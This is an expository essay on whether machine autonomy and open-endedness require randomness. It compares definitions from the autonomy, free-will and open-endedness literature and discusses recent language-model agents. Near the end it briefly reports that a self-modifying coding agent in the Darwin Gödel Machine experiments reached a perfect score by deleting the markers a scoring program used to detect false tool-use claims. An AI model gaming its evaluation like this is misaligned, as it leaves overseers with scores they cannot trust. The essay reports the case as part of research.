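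The uncertainties are in the system and its surroundings. Antsaklis deliberately leaves the means by which a system achieves its goals out of the definition, so it makes no difference whether the controller follows a fixed rule or draws random numbers. He expresses the level of autonomy as

L = M_G × M_U

where M_G measures the goals the system achieves and M_U the uncertainties under which it achieves them. Suppose two robots deliver the same parcels, but one needs a porter whenever a trolley blocks the corridor and the other finds a way round. The second has the larger M_U and so the higher level. Antsaklis makes the same comparison between a simple thermostat, which residents have to adjust when they go out or go to bed, and a smart one that uses occupancy sensors. He concedes that systems are harder to compare when their goals differ as well.

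In *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems*, Kugele, Petrovska and Gerostathopoulos measure autonomy only by how often a machine needs its user. One of their measures is the fraction of time steps without user input, which is 0.5 for a machine that needs a message every other minute and 0.999999 for one that needs a message once in a million minutes, or about every 1.9 years. They note that even an alarm clock technically reaches one of their two highest levels, although it is far less sophisticated than the other machines there.

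### Definitions that require chance

Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, distinguishes automated from autonomous systems quite differently. She calls a system *automated* if it reasons by clear if-then-else rules and always gives the same output for the same input, unless something fails. An *autonomous* system reasons probabilistically, making a best guess from its sensor data, and may respond differently to the same input.

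This definition combines two properties that don't always occur together. Suppose the delivery robot thinks it is equally likely to be at junction A or junction B. Its camera shows a red door, which it would see 80 per cent of the time at A and 20 per cent of the time at B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is at A is now

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and the robot turns left because A is more likely. It has made a best guess from uncertain data, as Cummings's autonomous systems do. But the same starting probabilities and the same picture will always give 0.8 and a left turn.

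Some estimators do use random numbers. A *particle filter* keeps, say, 1,000 guesses about where the robot is. It shifts each guess by the robot's measured movement plus a small random error, and favours the guesses that best fit the sensor readings. Different seeds give slightly different estimates, so the robot may turn differently when A and B are nearly tied. If the seed is fixed, the same readings always produce the same turn. An engineer who fixed the seed to look for a bug would therefore make the robot automated by one half of Cummings's definition, without changing how it reasons or who directs it. The robot would remain autonomous by the other half.

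Cummings may be thinking of machines in use, where no two sets of sensor readings are identical. But small differences in the readings can change a close decision in a deterministic machine too. Elsewhere in the paper, she attributes the shift from automated to autonomous systems to growing uncertainty and incomplete rules, and mentions an autonomous thermostat that estimates when its owner will come home. Both remarks fit Antsaklis's definition better than her own.

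In *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, Sanchis (2007) considers one ability of a software agent at a time and deliberately makes nondeterminism a requirement for autonomy. An agent is autonomous with regard to its mobility, for example, if it can choose nondeterministically among several ways of moving and can change its choice while it runs. By "nondeterministic" he means that the same inputs can produce different outputs. The agent he built uses probabilities, so it is stochastic in the strict sense.

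This agent travelled around a network of Linux computers and collected the names of logged-in users. A deterministic part of the program first chose between a circular tour and a jump to a random machine. A random part then kept that choice, forced a random jump or ended the agent's run. Sanchis argues that the deterministic part alone would be "a simple program" and that the random part alone would behave chaotically. The random part also prevents others from reliably controlling the agent through its inputs.

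This last argument has some merit. Someone who knows that the delivery robot turns right whenever the left corridor is blocked can send it right by parking a trolley in that corridor, and a robot that sometimes overrides its rule is harder to steer. However, it is worse at delivering parcels. If it had a 10 per cent chance of ending its run at each junction, it would get through ten junctions only about 35 per cent of the time.

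This protection doesn't require real chance either. In *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, Sanchis (2018) builds a similar model, in which an agent makes a predictable choice and can then replace it with a random one. For example, an agent that would normally walk in fine weather may suddenly take the car, take the bicycle or stay at home. Sanchis allows an ordinary computer program to make the random choice and considers its quality secondary. If that program were a PRNG, the agent would still be deterministic. Sanchis therefore needs a choice that observers can't predict from the inputs they see, and in the later model he replaces determinism and indeterminism with predictability and unpredictability.

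The physicist Briegel (2018), in *On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, gives randomness a larger role. He asks how a machine that obeys the laws of physics could have any freedom, and answers with a model he calls *projective simulation*. The agent stores short episodes of its experience in a network. When the delivery robot sees a crowded lift lobby, this activates a memory of an earlier one, which may activate a memory of a detour past the kitchen. This random walk through memories continues until one triggers a movement. The agent can also combine fragments of memory into episodes that never happened. Rewards then change the odds of each step.

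Briegel starts from simple animals, which only react to the present stimulus. Memory lets an agent draw on its past, and simulation lets it try out possibilities before it moves. But without randomness, he argues, its past would still determine everything it does. He prefers quantum randomness on principle, but grants that the source of the randomness usually makes no practical difference.

A good pseudorandom number generator could serve most of the purposes for which Briegel uses chance, for the same reason that it could replace Fink's radioactive source. The only difference would be that the agent's past would determine its future. That difference matters greatly to someone who already believes that determinism rules out freedom, but there is no independent reason in Briegel's model to believe this.

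### Four machines

If autonomy means pursuing goals without step-by-step direction, it can occur with or without chance:

| | Little or no autonomy | More autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic | A thermostat | A planner with several goals that always takes the action it rates highest |
| Stochastic | A machine that rolls a die to choose each turn | A planner with several goals that sometimes draws at random among good actions |

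The thermostat has one homeostatic goal and a fixed rule. The dice-rolling machine is much harder to predict, but it has no goals. Moving down a column adds chance, and moving to the right adds goals and the means to pursue them.

Someone who rejects this sense of autonomy would sort the machines differently:

| | Thermostat | Dice-rolling machine | Deterministic planner | Randomised planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
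| Covrigaru and Lindsay | Not autonomous: one goal | Not autonomous: no goals | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Antsaklis | Autonomous at a low level | Not autonomous: no goals | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Cummings | Automated | Unclear: varied output without reasoning | Automated | Autonomous |
| Sanchis | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
| Briegel | Not free | Not free | Not free | Free if chance works on its memories |

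Everyone cited here either excludes the dice-rolling machine or has trouble classifying it, so nobody treats chance as sufficient for autonomy. They disagree about whether the deterministic planner is autonomous. Opinion is divided even on the thermostat, since Sanchis reports that other researchers on software agents count it as autonomous.

### The luck objection

Anyone who denies that the deterministic planner is autonomous has to explain what the randomised one gains from its random draw. Suppose the 70/30 robot weighs its goals, finds both corridors acceptable and chooses between them using a random number from a quantum source. We restore it to the same state ten times, and it goes left seven times and right three times. Its goals, memories and reasoning are the same in every run, so nothing about the robot explains why it goes right in those three. It has no more control over the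 result than over a stranger's coin toss.

Philosophers call this the luck objection and usually raise it against theories in which human free will depends on indeterminism. Some go further, such as McGinn, who argues in *Freedom As Determination* that freedom requires determinism.

Briegel raises an objection to his own approach. If a machine with a deterministic program is the slave of that program, adding chance makes it "the slave of a random program", a phrase he credits to Sandu Popescu. He answers that chance in his model produces variations on behaviour the agent has already learned, which are likely to make sense, whereas random changes to an ordinary circuit could make it meaningless. This explains why the randomness is useful, but the agent still doesn't control which variation comes up.

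Another reply places chance before the choice. In *two-stage* models of free will, which Sanchis traces to the American philosopher William James, chance may help produce the options, but the agent chooses among them by its own standards. According to The Information Philosopher's *Standard Argument*, chance generates alternatives and does not directly cause the action. Suppose the robot randomly draws three of ten routes to the delivery point and takes the shortest of the three. The choice reflects its goal, because it never takes a longer route when it has considered a shorter one.

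Luck still affects which routes it considers. The shortest of the ten will be among its three only 30 per cent of the time, while a robot that checked all ten would always find it. Random sampling is useful when there are too many routes to check, but a PRNG is enough for that. Sanchis's own model makes the random choice last, not first, so the objection applies to it in full.

The objection shows that chance adds no control. It doesn't show that chance takes autonomy away. If both corridors serve the robot's goals, it loses nothing by drawing a number, and a draw that keeps the medicine thief guessing serves one of its goals. The randomised planner is therefore as autonomous as the deterministic one. (The computer scientist Scott Aaronson looks for freedom in a third possibility, uncertainty that no probabilities describe.)

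### Choosing in a deterministic world

*Compatibilism* is the view that free will is compatible with determinism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), philosophers sometimes state it as a claim about moral responsibility, because they usually consider free will necessary for moral responsibility. A version of compatibilism for machines can claim much less.

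John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, offered such a version in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005), which divides a decision into two parts. The machine first works out which actions are possible and what each would lead to, then takes the one whose result it prefers. His simplest example is "greedy John", who can get $2 million by one action or $1 million by another. John prefers more money, so the theory implies that he will take the first action.

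The first part uses a theory that is nondeterministic in the strict sense, because it lists the result of each action without predicting which action will occur. The second part picks one action by a fixed rule. So the machine is deterministic, even though its model of its situation contains open options.

Whether a machine has this kind of free will depends on its structure. Suppose one robot predicts that it will deliver its parcel in two minutes if it turns left and fifteen if it turns right, so it turns left. Another turns left because that instruction is stored in a table. They behave identically and both pass the replay test, but only the first compares consequences. McCarthy drew the same distinction between noughts-and-crosses programs that consider their moves and programs that look them up. Chess programs can use tables when five or fewer pieces are left, but they have to look ahead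 for the full game. By this standard, a trained network that goes straight from a camera image to a turn doesn't have simple free will, even if it drives well.

McCarthy hoped that experiments could detect the difference in animals. An ape would move a lever to send a prize left or right through six baffles, which together have 64 possible settings. If it practised on 32 settings and then managed the other 32 without further trial and error, it would probably be tracing the prize's path in its head. The same test would work for a robot whose makers kept its program secret, though a network that had learned a general pattern might also pass.

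A critic may object that the robot could never have turned right, because its preferences and its prediction determined its choice. Dennett's answer in *Freedom Evolves* (2003) is to test what a machine can do by making small changes to its situation. He uses the example of two chess programs that play each other repeatedly on a deterministic computer, with a PRNG to vary the games. Suppose one of them loses a game that castling would have saved. Replaying the exact game would show only that the program is deterministic, because it would make the same move again. To find out whether it was able to castle, Dennett would look at similar positions. If the program often castles in those, it had the ability and failed to use it. If its design keeps it from ever considering the move, it lacked the ability.

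McCarthy and Dennett agree on much of this, but Dennett thinks free will requires a complex system. McCarthy disagrees and regards greedy John as about the simplest case possible. To keep it simple, he leaves out features such as awareness of having a choice, praise and blame, and the mixed strategies that help in rock-paper-scissors. He offers the name "imitation free will" to readers who object on philosophical grounds to calling it real.

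Christian List, who with Marcus Pivato defended chance at higher levels of description, goes further and argues that an agent could have done otherwise even if each physical state leads to only one action. He judges what an agent could have done from a description of its beliefs, goals and options, which fits many different physical states. Some of those states may lead to a left turn and others to a right turn, so both turns are possible for the agent as described.

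This view faces a difficulty with machines like the deterministic planner. If the planner's goals and beliefs are enough to settle its choice, it has only one possible turn at the agent level too. If they are not enough, something like a rounding error decides between left and right, and the luck objection applies again at that level. List can reply that we can't explain an agent's decision without treating its options as open. But that is a reason to describe the planner as having options, which McCarthy's account already does without a separate level. *Free will is real*, a paper in *Philosophical Psychology*, builds on List's work but tries to explain the ability to act otherwise in empirical terms, without a sharp divide between the physical and agent levels.

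### Language-model agents

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applies the ideas of Dennett and List to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act. For free will, he requires an agent to pursue goals intentionally, have genuine alternatives and control its actions. According to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will*, an agent has genuine alternatives if deliberation and foresight give it several options, even if it doesn't escape causality. An agent controls its actions if its own states or intentions cause them, rather than chance or outside force.

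Martela concluded that two agents, Voyager and Spitenik, have what he calls functional free will. Voyager plays the video game Minecraft. Spitenik is a fictional killer drone, so its behaviour is evidence only of what Martela imagined. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, also starts from Dennett's compatibilism and applies it to language models as deterministic systems, emphasising whether they respond to reasons.

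One could resist these conclusions by denying that such systems are agents in the relevant sense. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier questions whether language models can be called agents and wants AI researchers to use the word more narrowly, as philosophers of action do. She is not answering Martela, whose agents have memory and planning added to the model. But if her narrower sense excludes those agents too, they fail his first condition, whether or not they meet the other two.

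Martela's main argument, according to The Debrief, is that we have to assume the latest agents have free will if we want to understand them and predict what they will do. Whether we need that assumption depends partly on the observer, as Covrigaru and Lindsay found with autonomy. Another Minecraft player will predict Voyager best by asking what it is trying to build. An engineer who has the weights, the seed and the full inputs can rerun Voyager and get its next move without assuming anything about its will, although the rerun alone won't tell her why it made that move.

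None of Martela's three conditions requires chance. If Voyager ran at temperature 0 on a server that always rounded the same way, it would still set goals, compare plans and act on the result. It might even meet the control condition more easily, since it would not sample any of its words at random.

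## What would make a machine's autonomy open-ended rather than merely random?

A machine can work alone for years and do only what its designers expected. Its autonomy is open-ended only if it keeps producing behaviours or goals that its designers could not have described in advance. Randomness alone does not achieve this. Over 1,000 junctions, the 70/30 robot has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of turns, far too many to write out, but the phrase "every possible string of lefts and rights" describes them all.

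Researchers have proposed several criteria that might separate open-endedness from this kind of variety. We can compare five of them by applying each to the same machines:

- a coin-flipper, which uses a physical source of randomness to print "heads" or "tails" once a second
- a chess engine, here a finished deterministic program that looks ahead and plays the move it scores highest
- an evolutionary program like the one that produced Karl Sims's falling creatures, running on an ordinary computer with a PRNG and a fixed seed.

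### Twins that grow apart

Fink's 2019 list of characteristics for what he calls non-deterministic autonomy includes more than true randomness. The system must modify itself and develop in a unique way that nobody can reproduce. Its designers may give it only basic laws and tools at the start. Two identical systems must diverge as they develop.

The coin-flipper meets much of this list. Two identical coin-flippers will on average first disagree at the second toss, and the chance that they still agree after 100 tosses is about 1 in 10³⁰. Nobody can reproduce the record of tosses without copying it, and the designers gave the machine very little to start with. The coin-flipper fails to qualify as open-ended only because it doesn't modify itself. Its rule is the same after a billion tosses as it was before the first.

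A slightly more elaborate machine arguably meets that demand too. The delivery robot could choose its turns using Pólya's urn, which starts with one white ball and one black ball. The robot draws a ball at random, turns left if it is white and right if it is black, then returns it with another of the same colour. Each turn therefore makes the same turn a little more likely next time. One robot may end up going left 90 per cent of the time and its twin 20 per cent, since every long-run share is equally likely. Each has a unique history, has changed its own odds and has permanently diverged from its twin, but it can still only turn left or right. Fink could reply that a change of odds is too slight to count as self-modification, but he would then need to say which modifications do count, and divergence would not help him do that.

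If both twins receive exactly the same inputs, the divergence condition is the replay test, except that it requires the opposite result, and it detects only chance. Deterministic machines can also diverge if their inputs differ. For example, two delivery robots that learn from experience will differ after a year in different hospitals, even if they started with the same seed.

The chess engine doesn't meet the criteria, since it never changes and an identical copy would play the same moves. The evolutionary program starts from simple rules and keeps altering its designs, but with a fixed seed, an identical copy produces the same creatures in every generation. Replacing the pseudorandom number generator with a Geiger counter would give the program a much stronger claim to meeting all the criteria, although its creatures would be no more inventive.

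### New to an observer, but learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness in terms of how well an observer can predict what a system produces. The system produces a series of artifacts, such as designs, moves or papers. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) is the error in that prediction, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is its average over any randomness in the system.

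The system shows *novelty* if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In other words, if the observer stops learning at any point, something harder to predict always lies further ahead. The system is *learnable* if, for every T and all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

so that seeing more of the past always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. A system is open-ended for that observer if it meets both conditions.

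A machine that keeps flipping the same coin passes the learnability condition, although people sometimes say that the condition excludes random machines. Suppose the coin is fair but an observer doesn't know this, and she predicts each toss from the share of heads so far, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. After t tosses, her average squared error on the next one is 1/4 + 1/(4t), which is 0.275 after ten tosses and 0.2525 after a hundred. Her predictions keep improving, though by less and less. The coin-flipper fails on novelty, because the millionth toss is no harder to predict than the next one. Pólya's urn also fails on novelty, because after any number of draws, the chance of white is the same for every future draw.

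Hughes and colleagues use a television that shows random noise to illustrate that randomness alone doesn't make a system open-ended. A different television, which somebody keeps switching to an arbitrary new kind of noise, fails the requirement of learnability. Each switch may surprise the viewer, but seeing the old channels doesn't help her predict the next one.

However, some purely random machines meet both conditions. Suppose the delivery robot stands in an endless corridor and tosses a fair coin every second to decide whether to move one metre left or right. The best forecast of its later position is its present one, and the average squared error equals the number of tosses between the two. An observer who has seen 10 tosses has an error of 2 for the position after toss 12 and 100 for the position after toss 110. An observer who has seen 109 tosses has an error of only 1 for the position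 after toss 110. Later positions are always harder to predict and more history always helps, so the robot meets the definition of open-ended even though its position is just a running total of coin tosses.

Hughes and colleagues suggest a practical adjustment, subtracting from the loss an estimate of the part due to irreducible noise. This would exclude the robot, because all of the observer's error about its position comes from such noise and nothing would remain. With the adjustment, the definition measures how much the observer still has to learn. That amount depends on what the observer knows, since one who had the seed of a PRNG would find no irreducible noise in its output.

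This dependence on the observer is deliberate. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, and an alien who knows far more about aircraft finds nothing new in them. The system is open-ended only for someone in between, such as an engineering student.

A finished chess engine has a fixed policy, so an observer with enough patience and memory would eventually have nothing left to learn from it, though its training may be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues treat the successive policies that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, produced in training as its artifacts. These policies kept beating human experts, even those who had improved by studying earlier versions, so the training was open-ended for them. An average player would at some point find AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, too strange to learn from, and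 an oracle who already knew the perfect strategy would never be surprised.

Evolutionary programs can also pass the test for a time. In POET, a program that evolves simulated terrains together with agents that learn to cross them, random changes produce unfamiliar terrains. Each change is small, so an observer can predict a terrain's features fairly well from its ancestors. The same would be true if the random seed were fixed, provided the observer didn't know the seed. But POET will run out of novelty once its agents can cross every terrain it can represent.

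### Goals that nobody supplied

A system could be open-ended in this sense without being autonomous. One of Hughes and colleagues' examples is a research laboratory whose papers are always surprising but make sense to a student who has read the earlier ones. The laboratory would meet the definition even if an outsider assigned every topic. A different criterion is whether a machine keeps forming goals that nobody gave it. Hughes and colleagues mention such agents and note that the sequence of goals can itself be open-ended.

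van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, offer a more exact version of this idea, although they propose it as a test of agency. An agent's actions and goals must always depend on three things: what it has learned and achieved as an individual, the ways it is able to act, and its surroundings. The actions it takes and the goals it forms must in turn change these. A Mars rover fails, because it isn't up to the rover whether to explore. They also treat the self-driving laboratory, which forms hypotheses and tests them by experiment without human feedback, as a case where people still prescribe what the machine does. They concluded that the language models of the time were not agents, but that adding memory and tools might produce one.

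The coin-flipper has no goals, and the chess engine's only goals are subgoals of winning. In Sims's program, the experimenter chose speed as the goal. POET comes closer to open-ended autonomy because it produces new tasks for its agents, but its makers decided what counts as a good task.

Self-made goals need not be open-ended either. Suppose the delivery robot, when idle, picks one of the hospital's 400 rooms that it has not visited lately and checks whether the corridor outside is clear. Nobody sends it to a particular room, and its choice depends on its own history, but its designers could list all 400 goals. Covrigaru and Lindsay would not see this as a problem, since they deny that an autonomous system's goals must be new. To be open-ended, the robot would need a way to build new goals out of earlier ones, such as finding out why the corridor near the kitchen is always blocked on Tuesdays.

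### Output the designers cannot explain

The Lovelace test is named after Ada Lovelace, who thought that Babbage's engine could not originate anything. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed it in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001) to replace Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person, which they thought encouraged trickery. As Riedl restates it in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014), a machine passes if it produces an output through a repeatable process rather than a hardware fluke, and neither its designer nor anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how. According to the survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), the explanation has to appeal to the machine's architecture, knowledge base and core functions.

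The demand for a repeatable process is hard to reconcile with Fink's demand for development that nobody can reproduce. A coin-flipper can repeat its process but not its results, so it might satisfy both. It still fails the Lovelace test because its designer, who can't predict the next toss, can explain it completely once it has happened: the noise source gave a 1, and 1 means heads. She can also explain the chess engine's moves by going through its search, however much they surprised her. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), an article on the test, warns against treating surprising results as creativity.

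Riedl reports the objection that no machine can pass the test, because anyone with the resources to build a machine could also explain its output, given enough time. Even if the machine learns, its builder could work out which data led to the output. For the evolutionary program, this is easy in principle, because the fixed seed lets the builder rerun the program and trace a creature's ancestry one mutation at a time.

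A complete record of the arithmetic inside a neural network shows how it produced an answer, but a person may learn nothing useful from it. Whether such a record counts as an explanation depends on how much understanding the test requires. If the test requires an account that a person can follow, many trained networks would pass for some of their outputs because nobody can give one. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit would probably pass too, since it relied on disconnected parts of the chip in a way that could not be explained from the circuit diagram. But a machine could then stop passing because somebody published a good analysis of it, even though its behavior had not changed.

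The Lovelace test also judges one output at a time. A machine that produced one output its designer could not explain, then only repeated it, would pass. Riedl's version requires more variety. A human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story, and keeps adding constraints on its content until the machine fails to satisfy them all. A story generator of 2014 could not handle such requests, while present-day language models can satisfy many of them. But the new ideas in the test come from the evaluator, so a high score shows that a machine can produce a wide range of work when someone directs it.

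### Descriptions in symbols

In *Syntactic Autonomy*, Rocha (1999) ties open-endedness to how a system stores information. Some systems react only to their present input and state, while others can also consult a memory that stays the same until something reads or changes it. Rocha attributes agency in a strong sense only to systems with such a memory, and argues that open-ended evolution requires the memory to be symbolic.

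The argument comes from John von Neumann's work on machines that reproduce. His machine carries a description of itself, because copying itself by inspecting its own parts would be harder the more complicated it was. A constructor follows the description to build the offspring, and a copier duplicates the description without interpreting it. If a random error changes the copied description, the offspring can build something different and pass the change on. According to Rocha, this kind of reproduction, together with mutation, allows complexity to increase without limit.

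The symbols have to be *inert*, meaning that their physical behaviour puts almost no limit on which sequences can occur. In DNA, for example, nearly any sequence of units is possible, and the cell itself uses a separate code to translate the sequence into a chain of amino acids. With 20 kinds of amino acid to choose from, a chain of 100 has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, and each added link multiplies that number by 20. The code is still limited to describing what amino acids can make.

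Rocha also reported experiments on how something like symbols might arise. The experiments used a row of cells, each on or off, in which every cell updates based only on its neighbours. The task was for the whole row to switch on if most cells were on at the start, and off otherwise. Earlier researchers had evolved rules that sent patterns along the row like signals, and collisions between these patterns produced the answer. Starting from such rules, Rocha evolved new ones for this task and a related one, in which the row should switch on only if both halves had a majority of cells on. On rows of 149 cells, one new rule solved the original task 78 per cent of the time and the related one 77 per cent. The earlier rules solved the related task 66 to 71 per cent of the time. The result suggests that evolution can adapt one system of signals to more than one use, but two similar tasks are far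 from open-endedness, and Rocha grants that these signals are not full symbols.

The coin-flipper fails the condition because it has no memory. The chess engine stores positions as symbols, which gives it agency in Rocha's strong sense, but it has no descriptions of itself to copy and vary. The evolutionary program has strings that describe creatures, a procedure that builds creatures from them, and mutation. The program as a whole meets the condition, but no single creature does, because the experimenter's software does the copying and building.

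Symbolic memory is compatible with determinism. If an engineer counts the memory as part of the robot's state, the robot again only reacts to its present state and input. Rocha anticipates this objection and replies that a description that ignores the symbols would miss the difference between organisms and simpler systems that copy themselves.

The five criteria give these results:

| | Coin-flipper | Chess engine | Evolutionary program, fixed seed |
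| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fink | Partly: twins diverge, but it never changes its rule | No | Partly: it changes its designs, but twins match |
| Hughes and colleagues | No: later tosses are no harder to predict | No, once training is over | For a time, if the observer lacks the seed |
| Own goals | No | No: only subgoals | No: the experimenter sets the score |
| Bringsjord and colleagues | No | No, if tracing the search counts as an explanation | Only if tracing the ancestry doesn't count |
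| Rocha | No: no memory | No: no reproduction | Yes, for the program as a whole |

Of these, the definition by Hughes and colleagues, with irreducible noise subtracted, best separates open-ended from random behaviour. It excludes the coin-flipper, the urn and the wandering robot, and it can be applied without knowing whether a machine contains a source of chance. It applies only to output, so open-ended *autonomy* also requires that nobody direct the machine step by step. Rocha's condition is more a proposal for how a machine could keep meeting this definition than a rival to it.

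### Why a closed machine must repeat itself

The evolutionary program can't meet the novelty condition forever if it runs on a computer with fixed memory. A machine with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. If it is deterministic and closed, meaning that nothing reaches it from outside, it must return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps. The same states then follow as before, so the machine repeats the same cycle forever. The small PRNG with 16 possible numbers needs four bits, and it repeats after 16 steps. An observer who remembered a whole cycle could predict everything afterwards without error.

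Like a PRNG's period, this limit rarely matters in practice, since 89 bits are enough to number every step of a machine that had taken a billion steps a second since the Big Bang. But memory also limits how much a machine can know and do at any one time, and that limit matters much sooner. A delivery robot with a full memory has to delete something before it can store the map of a new wing.

Letting a machine's memory grow makes endless novelty possible but doesn't guarantee it. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on, with as much storage as it needs, never repeats itself, even though it is deterministic and closed. But it isn't open-ended, because an observer soon learns the rule.

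New input can also keep a robot from repeating itself. But if its memory is fixed, its repertoire is still limited, because the rule that assigns one next state to each combination of state and input never grows. To keep acquiring skills, a robot therefore needs room to store them as well as something new to learn from.

Randomness is a form of fresh input that breaks the cycle, so the coin-flipper never settles into a repeating pattern, even with no memory. Random numbers can also get a search out of a dead end. But they can't add states, and if the machine's rule and odds stay the same, the share of time it spends in each state eventually stabilizes. If a computer simulates the robot in the endless corridor and stores its position in ten bits, it can represent only 1,024 positions, so the forecast error can't grow indefinitely. Random numbers also contain no information about the hospital,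 unlike a photograph of a blocked door.

Results from built systems are consistent with this argument. AdA, a DeepMind agent, learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. It kept gaining new abilities, but Hughes and colleagues report that novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to limits on the variety of tasks and the size of the agent's neural network, and conclude that both would have to grow for novelty to continue. They call such a system *finitely* open-ended, with a time horizon of about a month.

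By their definition, a language model trained on a fixed set of data isn't open-ended for an observer who can model that data. It may seem open-ended to a person, because the data cover more than anyone can remember. But the text a model receives while running is new input, and could in principle lead it to new combinations of ideas. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places present systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents, and puts language models with added memory somewhere in between.

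### Language models with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested what such models do when nobody gives them a task. The prompt told each model that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The model then worked in cycles, and its closing note from one cycle became its input for the next. It could store and retrieve text in a memory that lasted from cycle to cycle, and it could send messages to a human operator, who normally only replied. It could not run code or act on anything outside. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles a run, and sorted the 18 runs into three groups:

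| | Took up projects | Experimented on itself | Turned to philosophical inquiry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one run, o3 chose to study ant colonies. Ants mark good routes with a scent, and programmers have copied this in route-finding software. The model proposed adding a repellent scent for bad routes, worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a program to test the idea, and found four faults in the program by reading through it. In another run, Gemini predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by rereading its notes instead, then planned a new experiment in which it would predict only the type of action. One Opus run went from an old puzzle about identity to theories of consciousness.

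If each run had fallen into a group at random, with probabilities matching the column totals, three or more of the six models would have stayed in one group for all their runs only about 3 per cent of the time. So the consistency is probably real, although the sample is small and Szeider derived the groups from the same runs. The temperature settings don't explain it. They were all between 0 and 0.2, and Grok, the model that varied most, ran at 0.

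The runs had some outside direction. The prompt described the model as designed for "continuous exploration", and the operator's replies sometimes affected what came next. Opus and Sonnet averaged about eight messages a run and o3 fewer than one, so some models were influenced much more than others.

These agents meet the criterion of self-made goals better than any of the three machines in the earlier table. Nobody told o3 to study ants, and its notes from each cycle shaped its aims in the next, roughly as van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require. But Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training, so their developers had a large, though unintended, influence on the kind of goal each model chose.

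The other criteria give weaker results. The notes are symbolic memory in Rocha's sense, but the agents did not reproduce or vary themselves. Their weights stayed fixed, so they do not meet Fink's criterion of self-modification unless rewriting their notes counts. The Lovelace test gives no clear answer, because training may explain why o3 took up a project without explaining why it chose ants. On learnable novelty, an observer who had seen two runs of o3 could have guessed that the third would also be a project, though probably not its subject. Ten cycles are too few to tell whether the subjects would have kept being new. Szeider's software would warn an agent when its reflections became too similar, but they rarely did in runs of this length.

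### Programs that rewrite themselves

Some systems keep their discoveries and build on them. Voyager, a Minecraft agent, uses a language model to propose its next task and saves each successful skill as a program it can reuse. Its memory grows, although its learning procedure stays the same.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to fix and write software. The agent edits its own code to produce a new version, so each change can affect how later changes are made. The system tests the new version on programming problems and, if it still works, adds it to an archive of agents that can produce further versions. Weaker versions can stay in the archive because they may lead to better ones. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench,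 a set of real software faults, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages.

This system is the closest to what Rocha describes. An agent's code is a symbolic description that the computer can run and the agent can copy and alter. The system also meets Fink's requirement of self-modification, and because it samples from a language model, two runs would normally diverge. But it began with far more than basic laws and tools, since the language model had already learned from a vast amount of human writing. The system also never changed that model's weights.

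It does less well on the Lovelace test, because the researchers can read every change to the code. In a separate experiment, they scored agents on whether they stopped falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect such claims, a kind of change that designers seldom anticipate.

The researchers also chose the goal, which was a higher score. With a fixed set of problems, no further change could improve the score once a version had solved them all. The system would then need new problems, just as POET would need new terrains.

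## Is there unpredictability that probabilities cannot describe?

For the stochastic machines described so far, somebody knows the odds or could estimate them by watching long enough. In other cases, nobody can give reliable probabilities. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in the 1920s.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a red ball is 1/3, but the probability of drawing a black one could be anything from 0, if all 60 are yellow, to 2/3, if all 60 are black.

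If b is the number of black balls, the probabilities of red, black and yellow are 1/3, b/90 and (60 − b)/90. Someone who knows b has a single distribution, while someone who doesn't has a set of 61, one for each value of b from 0 to 60. Across the set, the probabilities of black and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but the probability of drawing one or the other is always 2/3.

Ellsberg reported that most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution is consistent with both choices. The first implies that black is less likely than red, and the second implies that black is more likely, since yellow is included in both bets. Both choices make sense for someone who compares the lowest possible chance of winning each bet, which is 1/3 for red against 0 for black, and 2/3 for "black or yellow"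 against 1/3 for "red or yellow".

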